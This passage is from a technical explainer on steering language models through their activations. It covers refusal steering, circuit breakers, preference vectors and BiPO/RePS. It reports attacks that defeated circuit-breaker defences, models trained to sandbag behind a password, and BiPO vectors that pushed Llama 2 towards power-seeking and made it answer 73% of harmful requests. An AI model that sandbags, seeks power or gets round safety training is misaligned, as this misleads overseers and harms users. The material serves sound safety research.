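Zou and colleagues used α = 5 and β = 0 and trained for only 40 to 80 steps with 16 examples per step, so the adapters saw at most 1,280 examples. "Low-rank" means that each adapter is the product of two thin matrices. An activation in the 13-billion-parameter model has 5,120 numbers, so a full weight matrix that maps one such vector to another has about 26 million entries, while an adapter of rank 8 has about 82,000. After training, the researcher can add the adapters to the original weights, so the model runs at its normal speed.

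### Results from 2023

Zou and colleagues compared the methods on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, with the standard scoring by probability. The percentages of correct answers, all from 2023, were:

| Method | Llama 2 chat, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2 chat, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Variant of Activation Addition | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
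| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |

Contrast vectors did best, raising the larger model's accuracy by 18.1 points. LoRRA achieved about two thirds of that gain without the additional inference compute. The reading vector added only 6.5 points, which left the model well below the accuracy obtained by reading its activations. Computing the direction separately for each question, as contrast vectors do, therefore made a large difference in this test.

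Simply telling the model to be truthful did not raise its score, although larger benchmarks have since shown that prompting can be hard to beat. If an instruction moves the activations in the right direction but not far enough, amplifying its effect would help. The test only compares the probabilities of prewritten answers, so it doesn't measure how truthful the steered model's own writing is.

In a second experiment, the researchers used LoRRA on models that play MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that score a player's choices for success, power-seeking and immorality. The opposed prompts asked the model to play a character who was "power-seeking and immoral" or "power-aversive and moral". These 2023 results are averages over 30 games:

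| Llama 2 chat model | LoRRA training | Reward | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Towards power and immorality | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7 billion parameters | Away from power and immorality | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13 billion parameters | Towards power and immorality | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13 billion parameters | None | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
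| 13 billion parameters | Away from power and immorality | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Training away from power and immorality lowered both scores by about 4 to 7 points. The reward hardly changed in the smaller model and rose slightly in the larger one. Training in the opposite direction made the smaller model clearly more immoral but barely changed the larger one. The effects are modest, and since the prompts combined power with immorality, the experiment can't show whether either can be controlled without the other.

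### Steering only when a condition holds

The adapters affect every prompt, as does a vector that a researcher adds unconditionally. Signed addition uses the input to choose a direction, but it still steers every time. Lee and colleagues instead use two vectors. A condition vector detects a type of prompt, such as a harmful request, and a behaviour vector produces the response, such as a refusal. Their method, Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), computes

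new activation = h + f × α × behaviour vector

where f is 1 if the prompt meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. CAST checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the prompt meets it, the method adds the behaviour vector at every later step.

CAST checks the condition by measuring the cosine similarity between the activation h and its projection onto the condition vector c, which simplifies to |h · c| / (|h| |c|). With c = (1, 0), the activation (2, 1) has a similarity of 0.89 and (0.2, 1) has a similarity of 0.20, so a threshold of 0.5 would trigger steering only for the first. The formula ignores the sign of h · c, so (−2, 1) also has a similarity of 0.89. In practice, Lee and colleagues apply another function to the projection, which changes the values.

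A search over the training data sets the layer, the threshold, and whether to steer above or below it. The results vary greatly between models, so researchers can't reuse one model's threshold for another. For harmful requests, steering applies above 0.558 at layer 2 in Zephyr and below 0.048 at layer 7 in Hermes 2 Pro.

The test used 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. For four of the seven models, the percentages of harmful and then harmless prompts refused were:

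| Model | No steering | Refusal vector always added | Refusal vector added on condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 1.8 billion parameters | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |

Always adding the vector makes the models almost useless, while adding it only when the condition is met removes nearly all of the unnecessary refusals. This difference is far larger than in the Vicuna experiment, probably because a harmfulness vector changes how dangerous a request appears, whereas a refusal vector directly pushes the model to refuse. However, the model gets no extra protection against harmful prompts that the condition misses. For Hermes 2 Pro, adding the condition lowered refusals of harmful prompts by almost 15 points.

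The harmless prompts in this test came from a general dataset and were easy to recognise, such as a request to name two countries that use the euro. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a harder case, harmless requests inside a jailbreak. Its detector wrongly triggered on 78% of them at first, and on none after the training data included harmless examples that resembled harmful ones. Steering with this detector cut the success rate of attacks on the HarmBench dataset from 93.5% to 5.5%. The detector never triggered on two standard question sets, so the model's answers to them were exactly the same as without steering, which an ungated vector can't guarantee.

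Lee and colleagues also combined conditions into rules, such as one that made a model refuse if a prompt contained hate speech or asked for a legal opinion. By reversing the comparison, they made it refuse everything outside one subject, which would be useful for a health assistant, for example. This restriction worked better for subjects very different from the others. Rules that added some refusals while removing others could interfere with each other.

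Other methods control steering more finely than a single on-off switch. *GAPS* (2026) describes one that uses a trained probe to scale the strength, and proposes separate switches for individual entries of the activation, which can change at every generated token. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) uses the condition to set the sign of the strength. Its models judged whether arguments were logically valid, and the strength was negative when the activations indicated a valid argument and positive otherwise. One version raised a small Llama model's accuracy by up to 15 points. This method relies heavily on the condition, since a detector that already recognises valid arguments could answer the question without any steering.

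### Circuit breakers

Conditional steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and depends on a separate detector. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead trained the model to disrupt its own activations when harmful content appears. The method is named after electrical safety switches and doesn't require identifying circuits in the network. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to begin with a refusal, but a jailbreak that gets past the first few words can often get the rest of the harmful answer. A circuit breaker is meant to interrupt that answer at any point, whichever attack produced it.

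The method trains adapters like those in LoRRA, but with a different loss. The training data has two parts. One contains harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them, because the request alone might make the model refuse before it represents anything harmful. The other contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, examples of proper refusals. The loss has a term for each part:

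rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity between the new and original activations on harmful text)

retain loss = distance between the new and original activations on ordinary text

If the original activation on a harmful answer is (2, 1) and the new one is (2, 0), the similarity and the rerouting loss are both 0.89. If the new one is (−1, 2), the two are at right angles and the loss is zero. The maximum in the formula stops training from pushing the activations past a right angle. Training starts with all of the weight on the rerouting term and ends with equal weight on both terms.

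The rerouting loss specifies which direction the activation must avoid but, unlike LoRRA, gives it no target, so the model may produce nonsense once it has started a harmful answer. The researchers suggested sending the activations towards a refusal or the end-of-text marker instead, but left this for later work.

They applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 and tested the models with nine kinds of attack, without having trained against any of them. The first four rows below give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded:

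| Test | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Another language model rewrites the request | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| Harmless requests refused, % | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
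| MT-Bench, a test of conversation (out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

The models kept nearly all of their general ability, but Llama 3 refused almost three times as many harmless requests. The researchers describe the method as preventing harmful outputs without sacrificing utility, which is hard to reconcile with that increase.

They also tried a simpler method that only reads activations. A probe checked every token of the answer, and the system replaced the answer with a refusal if any token looked harmful. Across five settings, attacks on Mistral succeeded 80.6% of the time with no defence, 14.3% with a small neural network as the probe and 11.2% with circuit breakers. For Llama 3, the figures were 32.6%, 6.8% and 3.1%. The probe therefore provided most of the protection without retraining the model. However, the attackers didn't know about the probe, and an attack that targeted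 it directly would probably succeed more often.

### Later tests of circuit breakers

The defence proved weaker in independent tests than the first results suggested. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate for a stronger attack on the model's internal input vectors, compared with the 9.6% and 15.7% that the original paper reported for this kind of attack. The attack requires direct access to the model, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot user could do the same.

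*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tested models with circuit breakers on 100 text prompts with automatically generated jailbreaks. The models responded safely to 65% of them in one case and 74% in another, compared with 99% and 87% for the study's own defence. The paper describes circuit breakers as sending activations to a predefined refusal direction. The 2024 loss does not do this, so the study may have tested a different method. Researchers also have little incentive to tune a rival defence well.

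*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) reports that circuit breakers often gave answers that were inconsistent or irrelevant to the question. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) looked at XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original circuit-breaker models had XSTest in their training data, so it was a poor test of how they treat such requests. When retrained without it, Llama 3 complied slightly less often and Mistral much less often, because Mistral had learned to produce gibberish as a defence.

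The diverted activations resist simple attempts to reverse them. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studied models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Applying the same edit to the activations for every input recovered 99% of the ability in ordinary versions of these models, but none in versions with circuit breakers, where fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. However, attacks tailored to each input do break circuit breakers, according to the paper.

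Public testing gave a more favourable result. In his October 2024 talk, Zou described a competition in which people tried to jailbreak 25 models through text alone. Most failed within about an hour, but some that combined circuit breakers with other techniques were still unbroken after a month. Zou said that someone with access to these models' internals could probably defeat them, and that they were probably not robust to fine-tuning.

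## Averaging chosen and rejected answers into a preference direction

Developers who train chatbots already have large collections of chosen and rejected answers, so a researcher can compute a direction from them without writing any pairs. However, the reason the chosen answer is better can change from prompt to prompt.

The pairs are also less closely matched than hand-written ones. *DCRM* (2025) points out that in some popular datasets, including a common version of UltraFeedback, the two answers come from different models and the label can simply follow a ranking of those models. If a stronger model wrote most of the chosen answers, the average difference will include that model's habits. Sampling both answers from the same model avoids this. UltraFeedback's labels come from AI feedback, although researchers often describe them as human preferences.

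### Teaching a model preferences before extracting them

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method for using such data, called Representation Alignment from Human Feedback (RAHF). It extends LoRRA, which trains adapters to reproduce an exaggerated contrast vector. LoRRA relies on the model already understanding the concept in its instructions. Liu and colleagues argue that a model with little training on human preferences has to learn them first, and they propose two ways to teach it.

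The single-model variant uses two long instructions. One describes a good, respectful and honest assistant, and the other a bad, disrespectful and dishonest one. The model learns to associate chosen answers with the good instruction and rejected answers with the bad one. The main term in the loss depends on this ratio:

ratio = P(answer | matching instruction) / (P(answer | matching instruction) + P(answer | opposite instruction))

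If an answer is three times as probable after the matching instruction as after the opposite one, the ratio is 0.75, and training pushes it towards 1. The two-model variant instead fine-tunes one copy of the model on the chosen answers and another on the rejected ones.

To extract the preference signal, the researchers run the same answer after the good instruction and after the bad one, then subtract the second activation from the first at each token, as Zou and colleagues did with their honesty prompts. They do not subtract a rejected answer's activations from a chosen answer's. In the two-model variant, they take the activations under the good instruction from the model trained on chosen answers and those under the bad instruction from the model trained on rejected ones. Two separately trained models may represent the same text differently for reasons unrelated to preferences.

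Finally, the researchers train adapters on the base model until its activations match the original ones plus 5 times the difference, at every second layer from 10 to 20 of the model's 32. Each token in the training data has its own target, so RAHF never averages the differences into one vector. The adapter weights store the result.

### How RAHF compared with DPO

Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on UltraFeedback and compared RAHF with several standard methods. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. On MT-Bench, it gave each of 80 two-turn conversations a score out of 10.

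| Method | AlpacaEval, % won | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers | 73.5 | 4.77 |
| Fine-tuning with instructions that describe answer quality | 61.8 | 4.54 |
| Reinforcement learning from a reward model | 44.7 | 4.78 |
| DPO | 83.7 | 5.68 |
| RAHF, one model | 87.4 | 5.51 |
| RAHF, two models | 87.0 | 5.74 |

Both variants beat DPO on AlpacaEval, but the single-model variant did worse than DPO on MT-Bench, and the two-model variant's lead there is negligible. Six volunteers who compared answers directly preferred the single-model variant to DPO in 41% of cases and DPO in 21%, with ties in the rest. For the two-model variant, the figures were 35% and 22%. The large win over reinforcement learning means little, because that baseline did much worse on AlpacaEval than simple fine-tuning and was probably badly tuned.

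The contrast with rejected answers seems to matter. In the two-model variant, the model trained on chosen answers had the same training settings as the fine-tuning baseline, which won 73.5% of comparisons. Training adapters on the exaggerated difference raised the win rate to 87.0%. LoRRA without preference training scored only 4.41 on MT-Bench. But RAHF trained its adapters on a second part of the dataset that DPO did not use, so some of its lead over DPO may come from the extra data.

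The method is also sensitive to its settings. Multiplying the difference by 1 or 10 instead of 5 lowered the AlpacaEval score to between 67.5% and 73.7%, well below DPO. Moving the two-model variant to layers 20 to 30 lowered the score to 26.9%. RAHF avoids the complications of reinforcement learning, but the two-model variant needs two full fine-tuning runs before the adapters are trained, compared with one for the DPO baseline.

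### A vector from 100 pairs

La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, dispense with training. Their method, PALRS, computes a difference in means directly from chosen and rejected answers to maths or coding problems:

1. Sample 100 pairs and run the model on each answer without its question.
2. Subtract the average activation on rejected answers from the average on chosen ones. Do this at several tokens of the chat template, just before the model would start its reply, and at every layer between 30% and 90% of the way through the network. Each difference is a candidate direction.
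3. Project each candidate r onto m, the average activation on chosen answers at the same layer, and keep the candidate with the largest positive projection, r · m / |m|.
4. Rescale this candidate to the length of m.
5. Add α times the rescaled vector at that layer while the model writes.

Suppose m is (10, 1) and the candidates are (2, 0) and (0, 3). Their projections onto m are 1.99 and 0.30, so the method keeps (2, 0). Rescaling it to the length of m gives (10.05, 0), and a strength of 0.2 adds (2.01, 0) to each activation. The strength is therefore a fraction of a typical activation's length, so it is easier to compare between models. La Cava and Tagarelli used strengths from 0.2 to 0.8 and found that 1.0 was too strong for every model.

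The projection rule is harder to justify. Much of m probably reflects what all the answers share, so a candidate can point towards m without separating chosen from rejected answers especially well. In the example, (0, 3) is the larger difference, but the rule discards it. The paper also simplifies the rule to the largest r · m, which is equivalent within a layer but favours layers with larger activations when comparing across layers.

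Leaving out the question also means that the model often can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so the vector may capture the form of a good solution, such as writing out each step, more than its correctness. In one example, Mia is 40 and Emma is 16 years older. The unsteered model used 16 as Emma's age and got the average age wrong, while the steered model wrote out 40 + 16 = 56 and got it right.

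La Cava and Tagarelli tested the vectors on shortened versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after steering with the matching vector:

| Model | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34 → 41 | 38 → 48 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 62 → 70 | 60 → 67 |
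| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 72 → 82 | 78 → 80 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 45 → 53 | 15 → 23 |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 75 → 77 | 52 → 60 |

The average gain is 7 points on each test. Scores on five unrelated benchmarks mostly changed little, although the 3-billion-parameter Llama lost about 3% on average with the maths vector. The gains are probably overstated, because the researchers tried different random samples of 100 pairs and different steering strengths, then reported the best settings. The shortened tests also have an average error of up to 2%, about the size of the smallest gains.

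The method took about 25 seconds to produce the steered 8-billion-parameter Llama for maths, compared with 2,444 seconds for DPO. The steered models matched or beat models trained with DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model, even when those methods had 10,000 pairs. But the published settings imply that the DPO model received only about 9 updates with 100 pairs and 39 with 10,000, at very low learning rates. The DPO models may have barely changed, so the comparison doesn't show that averaging 100 pairs works better than well-tuned preference training.

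### Can one vector carry general preferences?

Maths answers are good in similar ways, but a general preference dataset covers everything from poems to medical questions. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, tested fixed vectors on UltraFeedback with Gemma 2 2B. They averaged the differences between chosen and rejected answers over 1,000 pairs, using the activation at each answer's last token. They then added the average at layer 12 and measured the SimPO loss. With their settings, the loss for one pair is

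loss = −log σ(10 × (c − r) − 5)

Here c and r are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected answers, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The best results were:

| Method | Preference loss |
|---|---|
| No steering | 6.99 |
| Averaged vector | 5.64 |
| Averaged vector computed from sparse features | 5.39 |
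| Input-dependent adapter | 2.58 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 2.19 |

The sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very long list. The adapter also uses these features. It selects which ones to strengthen or weaken based on the current activation, then adds the resulting change to that activation, so its edit can differ at every token.

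Ferrao and colleagues argue that a fixed vector cannot represent general preferences, because what makes an answer better depends on the context. For example, if the better answer has 2 more units of detail for coding questions and 2 fewer for small talk, the average difference across equal numbers of each is zero. A larger dataset wouldn't help, because the differences would still cancel. An adapter whose output depends on the type of question can add detail to coding answers and remove it from small talk.

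The fixed vectors did even worse than the researchers suggest. If a model gave every chosen and rejected answer the same average log-probability, c − r would be zero and the loss would be 5.01. Both vectors had higher losses than this, so the results don't show that the steered model favoured the chosen answers. The ordinary vector's loss was also nearly the same at a strength of 0.1 (5.69) as at a strength of 2 (5.64). If the vector had caused the drop from the unsteered loss of 6.99, its effect should have been much smaller at the lower strength. A difference in how the researchers measured the unsteered loss may explain most of the drop.

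A classifier trained on the activations also barely separated the answers. At layer 12, it distinguished chosen from rejected answers with 54.75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It had only 800 training samples, so a classifier trained on more data might do better, but the result fits the claim that UltraFeedback has no strong linear preference direction. Ferrao and colleagues extend their argument to BiPO, which trains a fixed vector instead of computing it by averaging, but they did not test it.

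Despite the adapter's low loss, its win rate on a newer version of AlpacaEval fell from 8.5% to 1.0%, and its GSM8K score fell from 53% to 7%. Switching off its edits to features for style and formatting raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, whereas switching off edits to features for concepts such as honesty and safety raised it only to 2.63. The adapter had mostly learned to lower the loss through style and formatting. A direction averaged from the same data could have a similar bias.

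Averaging should be enough when the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones in much the same way for every prompt and the researcher wants that change everywhere, but it is not enough when the right change depends on the input. A quick way to check is to divide the pairs by topic and compute a vector for each group. If the vectors point in very different directions, their average is unlikely to represent any group well.

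A fixed vector can sometimes work across a wide range of prompts. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), researchers offered a model two tasks, added a vector to the tokens describing one task and subtracted the same vector from those describing the other. This controlled which task the model chose, and the effect was similar when one task was harmful and the other harmless. A random vector of the same size had no effect. However, the vector relates to the model's own choices between tasks, not people's judgements of answers, and the researchers decided which task to add it to and which to subtract it from.

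### Steering towards and away from values

A single value, such as security or achievement, is a narrower target than general preference. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tried to make models give less weight to one of ten values at a time. They took 594 statements that each endorse a value and had a language model write an opposing version of each. The steering vector was the average activation on the opposing statements minus the average on the endorsing ones, and DPO trained on the same pairs. Their own method, which needs no pairs, fine-tunes the model to give the target value the lowest rating on a survey while keeping its other ratings unchanged.

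They tested all three methods on Reddit posts whose writers ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone who has recently got out of debt refuses to lend money to a struggling friend. A model that gives less weight to security should be more willing to blame the writer. The table shows the average shift towards the expected verdict, in percentage points, with half credit for a neutral verdict:

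| Method | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey fine-tuning | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| DPO | 1.1 | −3.6 | 0.3 |
| Steering attention outputs | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Steering the residual stream | −0.8 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

The average effects of steering are small partly because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. For self-direction, steering Llama's residual stream shifted verdicts by 7.28 points the expected way, but for achievement it shifted them by 15.75 points the wrong way. The vectors could change the model's judgements, but not reliably as intended.

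DPO used the same pairs and did little better, so averaging is probably not the only problem. Agreeing with a general statement about security is very different from judging a dispute between friends, so a contrast between statements may not transfer to the stories. Wording also mattered for the survey method, where lowering the rating for conformity shifted verdicts in the wrong direction in all three models until Nie and colleagues rewrote the statements to describe actions rather than restraint.

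### Steering an evaluator away from its own text

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers, and these judges tend to favour their own writing. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to remove this bias from Llama 3.1 8B. They had it choose between its own summaries of news articles and those of GPT-3.5, and treated the majority vote of three other models as the correct choice. When Llama chose its own summary, they labelled the choice justified if the majority agreed and biased if it didn't.

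To compute the vector, the researchers subtracted the average activation on biased choices from the average on unbiased ones. They also trained a vector by gradient descent, fine-tuned the judge with DPO on the panel's choices, and tried a prompt that warned it about the bias. The percentages of votes that each method changed were:

| Method | Biased votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Justified votes for GPT-3.5 |
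|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0 | 100 | 88 |
| DPO | 49 | 11 | 8 |
| Averaged vector, authorship shown | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| Averaged vector, authorship hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Trained vector, authorship shown | 23 | 78 | 83 |
| Trained vector, authorship hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 |

A perfect method would score 100, 0 and 0. The averaged vector changed nearly all the biased votes, but also nearly all the justified votes for Llama's own summaries. It mostly made the judge vote for GPT-3.5, whichever summary was better. DPO corrected only half of the biased votes but left most of the justified ones unchanged. However, its training data covered all three groups, so it may have partly memorised the right choices.

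The choice of examples could explain the vector's behaviour. Every biased example was a vote for Llama's own summary. If most of the unbiased examples were votes for GPT-3.5's summary, subtracting the averages would give a direction for "choose the other summary" rather than for fairness. Balancing the unbiased examples between votes for each summary would weaken this confound. But making the judge fair still requires changing some of its votes and keeping others, and a fixed vector can do that only if the judge's activations already reflect which summary is better.

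The 97% figure also depends on the panel being right. When people checked the panel's choices, they agreed with 80.2% of them overall, but with only 43.8% in the cases that counted as biased. Many of the votes that the vector "corrected" may therefore have been right by human judgement.

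## Training a steering vector with a preference objective

Averaging activations produces a steering vector without measuring how that vector changes the model's answers. Another method starts with a vector of zeros and adjusts it by gradient descent to make the wanted answers more probable and the unwanted ones less probable. Its loss functions come from methods for fine-tuning whole models on preferences.

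### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization in 2023 as a shortcut for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the longer procedure, a developer first trains a reward model that scores answers. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores without moving far from a frozen copy of itself, the reference model. This trade-off has a known best solution:

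best probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

β sets how costly it is to move away from the reference model, and Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

reward = β × log(best probability / reference probability) + β × log Z

The usual statistical model of preferences assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the terms with Z cancel. The developer can therefore skip the reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons. For one pair, the loss is

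loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected))])

Here p is the probability of the whole answer under the model in training, and p_ref is its probability under the frozen copy. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses this loss to train models to express emotions, for example by pairing an angry answer with a neutral answer to the same query. The researchers adjust how strongly the model expresses the emotion by changing the number of training steps. With a steering vector, they could adjust the strength after training by scaling the vector.

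### From DPO to BiPO

Cao and colleagues keep the DPO loss but train only a vector. In their method, Bi-directional Preference Optimization (BiPO), the model in training is the original model with a vector v added at one layer, for every token. The reference is the same model without the vector, so there is no second set of weights. Writing p_v for a probability with the vector added and p_0 for one without it:

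margin(v) = log(p_v(wanted) / p_0(wanted)) − log(p_v(unwanted) / p_0(unwanted))

loss = −log σ(β × margin(v))

Suppose β is 0.1, and the vector raises the wanted answer's log-probability by 6 and lowers the unwanted answer's by 4. The margin is 10, β times the margin is 1, and the loss is 0.31. A vector with no effect has a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69, which is where training starts.

A vector trained only by adding it might not have the opposite effect when subtracted. For each batch of pairs, BiPO therefore draws a number d that is either +1 or −1. When d is −1, it subtracts the vector and swaps the labels, so the unwanted answer counts as the wanted one. A single formula covers both cases:

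loss = −log σ(d × β × margin(d × v))

Suppose subtracting the vector lowers the wanted answer's log-probability by 5 and raises the unwanted answer's by 3. The margin is −8. Multiplying it by d = −1 gives 8, and the loss is 0.37. If subtracting the vector also favoured the wanted answer by 8, the loss would be 1.17, and training would change the vector.

For a very small vector, the random sign makes no difference. Small changes to the activations have nearly linear effects, so subtracting the vector does the reverse of adding it. The sign only matters once the vector is large enough that its effects are no longer nearly linear.

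BiPO uses DPO's loss, but the theory behind DPO does not fully apply to it, so BiPO lacks DPO's guarantee. The theory assumes that training can give any answer any probability, whereas adding one vector to every activation can produce only a tiny share of the possible changes in probability.

### BiPO's results on Llama 2

Cao and colleagues tested BiPO mainly on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, applying the vector at layer 15. When asked whether it would want to become President of the United States, for instance, the unsteered model said it would not aspire to the role. Adding the power-seeking vector once changed the answer to a vague statement about how respected the office is. Adding it twice produced "Yes, I would definitely want to become President", and subtracting it twice produced an emphatic refusal.

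GPT-4 rated how strongly the answers showed each behaviour, from 1 to 4. On four personas, BiPO moved the ratings over a wider range than averaged vectors did. The researchers also added two vectors together, pairing power with wealth, and made-up facts with willingness to accept a worse goal. The average ratings were:

| Behaviour | No steering | Its own vector added | Both vectors added |
|---|---|---|---|
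| Power-seeking | 1.67 | 2.38 | 2.67 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.46 | 1.89 | 2.30 |
| Accepting a less helpful, harmless and honest goal | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| Made-up facts | 1.37 | 2.64 | 3.24 |

Cao and colleagues call this synergy. It also shows that the vectors do not control behaviours independently, because every behaviour increased further when they added a vector meant for a different one.

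BiPO differed most clearly from averaging on harmful requests. Adding its vector made Llama 2 answer 73% of them, whereas neither averaged vector had made it answer any. Subtracting BiPO's vector cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 16% to zero, while subtracting the better averaged vector cut it to 3%. These results fit the explanation that the averaged vectors failed because Llama 2 didn't behave as the appended answers implied. BiPO's loss depends on how probable the answers are under the steered model, so that mismatch affects the loss.

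Steering hardly affected general knowledge. On 1,710 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, accuracy was 45.9% without steering and between 45.4% and 46.0% with one of the four persona vectors added or subtracted. But this test used a strength of 1, and the model's responses clearly expressed a desire to be President only at a strength of 2.

The vectors also worked on two other models, Vicuna and a Chinese version of Llama 2, even when the prompts were in Chinese and the training pairs in English. Both models are fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, so their activations probably still resemble the original's. It would be more surprising if a vector transferred to a model trained from scratch.

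### How RePS changes the loss

Wu and colleagues argue that comparing the steered model with the unsteered one is a mistake when the desired behaviour is unusual. For example, a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge has a very low probability under the original model, and BiPO's loss encourages the steered model to keep the probability close to that.

BiPO's loss measures how far the probabilities of the answers have moved from where they started, so it can be close to zero long before the steered model would write the answer with the concept. Suppose the normal answer starts with a log-probability of −40 and the answer with the concept starts at −100. After some training, the vector brings them to −50 and −80. BiPO's margin is then 30, and with β at 0.1 the loss is only 0.05, so training has almost stopped. But the normal answer is still about 10 trillion times as probable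 as the one with the concept.

Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS) uses the probabilities themselves. When the vector is added, the loss is −log σ(s⁺), with

s⁺ = w⁺ × (log p(concept answer) / its length) − log p(normal answer) / its length

w⁺ = the larger of 1 and log p_0(normal answer) − log p_0(concept answer)

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so long answers have lower values even if each token is easy to predict. RePS therefore divides the log-probability by the answer's length, a step it takes from SimPO.

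The weight w⁺ gives more importance to answers to which the original model assigns low probability. For example, if the two answers in a pair have log-probabilities of −40 and −100, the weight is 60. Computing it still requires running the original model on each pair, so "reference-free" means only that the loss doesn't compare the steered probabilities with the original ones.

The second half of the loss trains suppression. RePS doesn't subtract the vector here. It uses projection, but only if the activation's score along the vector w is positive:

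new activation = h − (max(0, h · w) / |w|²) × w

With w = (1, 0), the activation (−2, 1) stays the same, whereas ordinary projection would change it to (0, 1). The normal answer is now the wanted one, and it has its own weight w⁻, which is the larger of 1 and log p_0(concept answer) − log p_0(normal answer). In the example, the difference is −60, so the weight is 1. RePS adds the two halves of the loss.

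RePS samples a positive steering strength from a fixed set at each training step. Earlier methods usually trained at one strength and tried others only after training. Wu and colleagues report that sampling the strength makes training much more stable.

This example suggests that RePS has less to do with preferences than its name implies. Suppose both answers have 50 tokens, and the average log-probability per token is −0.8 for the normal answer and −2 for the concept answer. Then s⁺ is 60 × (−2) + 0.8 = −119.2, and the loss is about 119.2. Raising the concept answer's average by 0.1 lowers the loss by 6, whereas lowering the normal answer's average by the same amount lowers it by only 0.1. So when the concept answer is unlikely, RePS mostly trains the vector to make it more probable. The language-modelling loss does the same and ignores the normal answer altogether. The main difference is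 that RePS gives the most unlikely answers the most weight. Wu and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out why RePS does better than the language-modelling loss.

### Scores on AxBench

On AxBench, where scores run from 0 to 2, Wu and colleagues obtained these results for single vectors and for prompting:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
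|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Language-modelling loss | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.322 | – | – |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 | – | – |

The Gemma 3 models generated longer answers on a smaller set of concepts, so their scores are not directly comparable with those for Gemma 2. RePS beats the other vectors in every column but beats prompting only on the smallest model.

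RePS's lead over the language-modelling loss shrinks from 0.104 on Gemma 2 9B to 0.011 and 0.041 on the two larger models. Wu and colleagues suggest that more extensive tuning on the larger models helped every method. They tried 168 combinations of settings for each method on the larger models, compared with 72 on the smaller ones.

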